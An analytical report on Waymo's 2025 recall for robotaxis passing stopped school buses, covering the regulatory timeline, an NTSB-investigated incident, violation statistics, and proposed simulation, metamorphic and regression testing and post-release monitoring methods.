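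Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault involved a software feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

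| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

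The filing links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reports no collisions. It states that Waymo successfully validated the fix before deploying it. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. Some of these five may have involved cars that Waymo had not yet updated, but that does not explain the later violations, which brought Austin's count to 23 by about 23 January (Education Week, 2026).

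### One fault or several?

The fault behind the recall probably does not explain every incident. Waymo did not deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September, but Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations going back to May 2025, according to Education Week, and Austin's violations began in the first week of classes in August. The recall filing also describes an analysis of "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that cars had sometimes passed them before.

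An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached an oncoming school bus on an undivided road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. It was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
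3. The car asked Waymo's remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals.
4. Another vehicle passed, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
6. The car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed.

There was no crash. The remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were inactive, but the design of the system also mattered, because the car drove on after a single reply that contradicted what its own cameras could have recorded. The November fix would not have helped, because it addressed a different error, in which the software put other vehicles' progress ahead of waiting for the bus.

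The preliminary report does not determine a probable cause. The NTSB is also examining an incident on 14 January and, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), one on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, or between January 2027 and January 2028.

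### Was a learned component responsible?

Public records do not show whether a learned model was at fault, and the box for the cause in the filing is empty. Developers commonly use learned models to predict what other road users will do, so the August change may have involved a retrained model. It may equally have been a change to ordinary code, or the mistake may lie in a hand-written rule about when to give way.

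In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the software's decisions in each incident, describe its tests and state how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The answers could resolve much of the uncertainty, but companies can keep such material confidential. In a separate case, where a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's answers to NHTSA has no text under several questions.

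If the predictor was a learned model, its score on held-out data could have improved even as this fault appeared. Developers often score predictors by the average distance between a road user's predicted and actual positions. School buses loading children are a tiny share of traffic, and wrongly predicting that a stopped bus is about to pull away produces an error of only a few metres. The harm came from how the rest of the software used the prediction.

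### The recall query

NHTSA's query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) puts this at nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a further recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

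According to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

Without the total number of incidents, "a majority" does not show whether the fix reduced the problem. The period after the fix is almost a year, while the period before it includes only about three months of school. Suppose NHTSA knew of 30 incidents in the 12 school weeks before the fix and 40 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to about 1.1.

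Austin's figures suggest a fall of this kind, so the fix may have helped, but it did not end the violations. The district recorded four more in the nine weeks after its November letter, less than half the earlier rate even after allowing for holidays. But only a few of Austin's first 23 violations came after the fix, so NHTSA must have counted many incidents that are missing from those early figures.

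Waymo's reply is about citations, which are a poor measure of how often its cars pass stopped school buses. A citation requires evidence from a camera or witness, and an authority willing to issue it. The first event that Waymo itself linked to the fault brought no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### How the crash record can still be good

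*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes per mile that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same areas, and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries. The first figure matches Waymo's statement in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) that it has twelve times fewer such pedestrian crashes. The study's results depend on how the researchers estimated unreported human crashes.

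The school bus incidents don't conflict with any of this, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. An absence of collisions is also weak evidence of how dangerous the behaviour is. If one illegal passing in 1,000 struck a child, 23 passings would have only about a 2% chance of producing a collision. By the rule for error-free trials, 23 passings without a collision would show only that the chance of a collision is probably below about 12% per passing.

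Waymo's cars might illegally pass school buses less often than human drivers do. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate of about 39.3 million illegal passings in one US school year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so this is about one passing per 84,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would illegally pass about 24 buses each week, compared with the 1.5 that Austin recorded. The comparison is rough because Austin is only one of Waymo's cities and many passings go unrecorded.

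Being better than human drivers is still a weak standard for this task. Drivers who pass school buses make separate mistakes, and correcting one driver does not change the others. Waymo's cars share software, and Waymo estimated in its filing that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, so any of them can make the same mistake in the same situation until Waymo finds the cause.

### What a systematic test would contain

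A tester could begin with the conditions that vary between encounters. NHTSA's request for information helps identify them, because it counts passing a bus as an incident while the bus is preparing to load, loading or finishing, and whenever the arm is out.

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Position of the bus | Ahead in the same lane; ahead in the next lane; oncoming; across a junction |
| Signals | Off; amber lights; red lights with arm moving out; red lights with arm out; arm folding back |
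| Road | One lane each way; two each way; two each way with a turning lane; divided |
| Children | None visible; waiting; boarding or leaving; crossing |
| View of the bus | Clear; stop arm hidden; lights hidden |
| Other drivers | All stop; some pass the bus; one waits close behind |
| Remote staff | Not asked; right answer; wrong answer |

These settings give 8,640 combinations, few enough to run in simulation. Covering every pair of settings could take as few as 20 tests, but those tests would probably not include the January incident's combination of an oncoming bus, a wide road, other drivers passing and a wrong answer from remote assistance.

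Most of the tests need no metamorphic relation, because the law provides the oracle. A car that must stop for a school bus has to remain stopped until the bus has finished its stop. The correct behavior depends on the road, since many US states do not require drivers on the far side of a divided road to stop. Each test has to run until the bus moves off. The recalled fault appeared in cars that had stopped or were stopping, so a test that ended once the car was stationary could miss it.

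Metamorphic relations help find the cause of a failure, and they allow testers to reuse recorded encounters by changing one detail. Let p(x) be the share of repeated simulations of scene x in which the car stays stopped for as long as the bus is loading. For a changed scene x′ that gives the car at least as much reason to wait, the relation is

p(x′) ≥ p(x).

| Change to the scene | Required behaviour |
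|---|---|
| Extend the stop arm | No less likely to stop and wait |
| Add a child beside the bus | No less likely to stop and wait |
| Keep the arm out for 60 seconds instead of 20 | Still waiting at the end |
| Put a public bus behind the waiting car | No less likely to wait |
| Let other drivers pass the school bus | No less likely to wait |
| Hide the arm but leave the red lights flashing | Still stops and waits |
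| Fold the arm, switch off the lights and clear the road | Drives on |

The relation with the public bus directly targets the recalled fault by giving the software another priority vehicle to avoid blocking. The last relation is necessary because a car that never moved would satisfy all the others. Such a car would also block traffic, which Waymo's feature was meant to prevent.

Testers also need to set a limit on the failure rate. A car that waits in 90% of simulations both before and after the arm extends satisfies the first relation but still drives past one bus in ten.

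### Testing again after an update

Regression testing means running earlier tests on a new version to check that it can still do what the old one could. Testers need to inspect the scenes that changed from pass to fail, because the total score can rise even when an update causes new failures. If the old version passes 9,700 of 10,000 scenes and the new one passes 9,800, the update may have fixed 150 scenes and broken 50, and all 50 could involve school buses.

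Waymo's August release also shows why developers should test the whole system. The update changed only how the software made predictions, so testing the existing priority-vehicle feature by itself would have shown nothing new. Testing the predictor alone might have shown an improvement.

A search program can look for changes that the existing scenes do not cover. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, compare two versions of a driving system by how badly each breaks the same metamorphic relation. For a scene s and a change q, they calculate the difference between the two violations, ΔE(s, q), and search for realistic pairs with

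ΔE(s, q) > 0.

In one example, s is a road with a pedestrian and q adds fog, after which the car should slow down. A large difference means the two versions respond to the fog inconsistently. The method found up to 287% more distinct severe differences than other search methods on a driving system in the CARLA simulator.

The method is suited to finding faults like the one introduced in August but, like other comparisons of two systems, it misses faults that both share. If another fault was already causing Waymo's cars to pass some buses before August, comparing the August and November releases would not have revealed it.

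Developers usually check a fix by replaying the failures that led to it. This can show that the known cause is gone, but other causes of the same behaviour may remain. Replays may also leave out parts of the service outside the car. For example, the car would pass a simulation of the January scene if the simulated remote staff always answered correctly.

The number of trials also limits what a test can show. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Another "two or three violations" followed, a district official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). Suppose each car met a bus every two minutes and never made a mistake. Those 240 trials would put an upper bound of 3/240, or 1.25%, on the failure rate. Waymo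 says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. With 2,000 encounters, a 1.25% failure rate would mean 25 violations a week, far more than Austin ever recorded. Even a perfect result in the parking lot would therefore not have ruled out the violations that followed.

### Monitoring after release

Some faults are too rare to find before release, so developers also have to watch for them afterward. Waymo identified an event through monitoring on 22 September, within days of the wide deployment, but took another eight weeks to finish updating its cars. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so it covered about 16 million miles in that time.

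Counting a specific behaviour can reveal a problem much sooner than counting crashes. Suppose cars wrongly pass one school bus in 10,000 encounters and the fleet has 3,000 encounters a week, so that 0.3 violations a week are normal. The chance of three or more in one week is then

1 − e^(−0.3) (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²/2) ≈ 0.004.

Three violations in the first week after an update would be strong evidence that something had changed, although the crash rate might stay the same.

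Such a count is only as accurate as the method of detecting violations. If the software fails to recognise an extended stop arm, a monitor that relies on the same software will record a legal passing. Cameras on the buses provide an independent check, and in Austin they revealed violations that the bus drivers had not reported. If school districts and robotaxi companies regularly exchanged footage, they could also estimate how many violations the companies' own monitoring misses.

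A company can reduce the risk before it knows the cause. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. on school days. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to, but the company disagreed with the demand. Waymo could also have set narrower limits, such as keeping cars away from known bus stops at those times or requiring two remote workers to agree before a car passes a school bus. Returning to the software used before August would have removed the fault named in the recall, but probably not the causes of the violations recorded before then.
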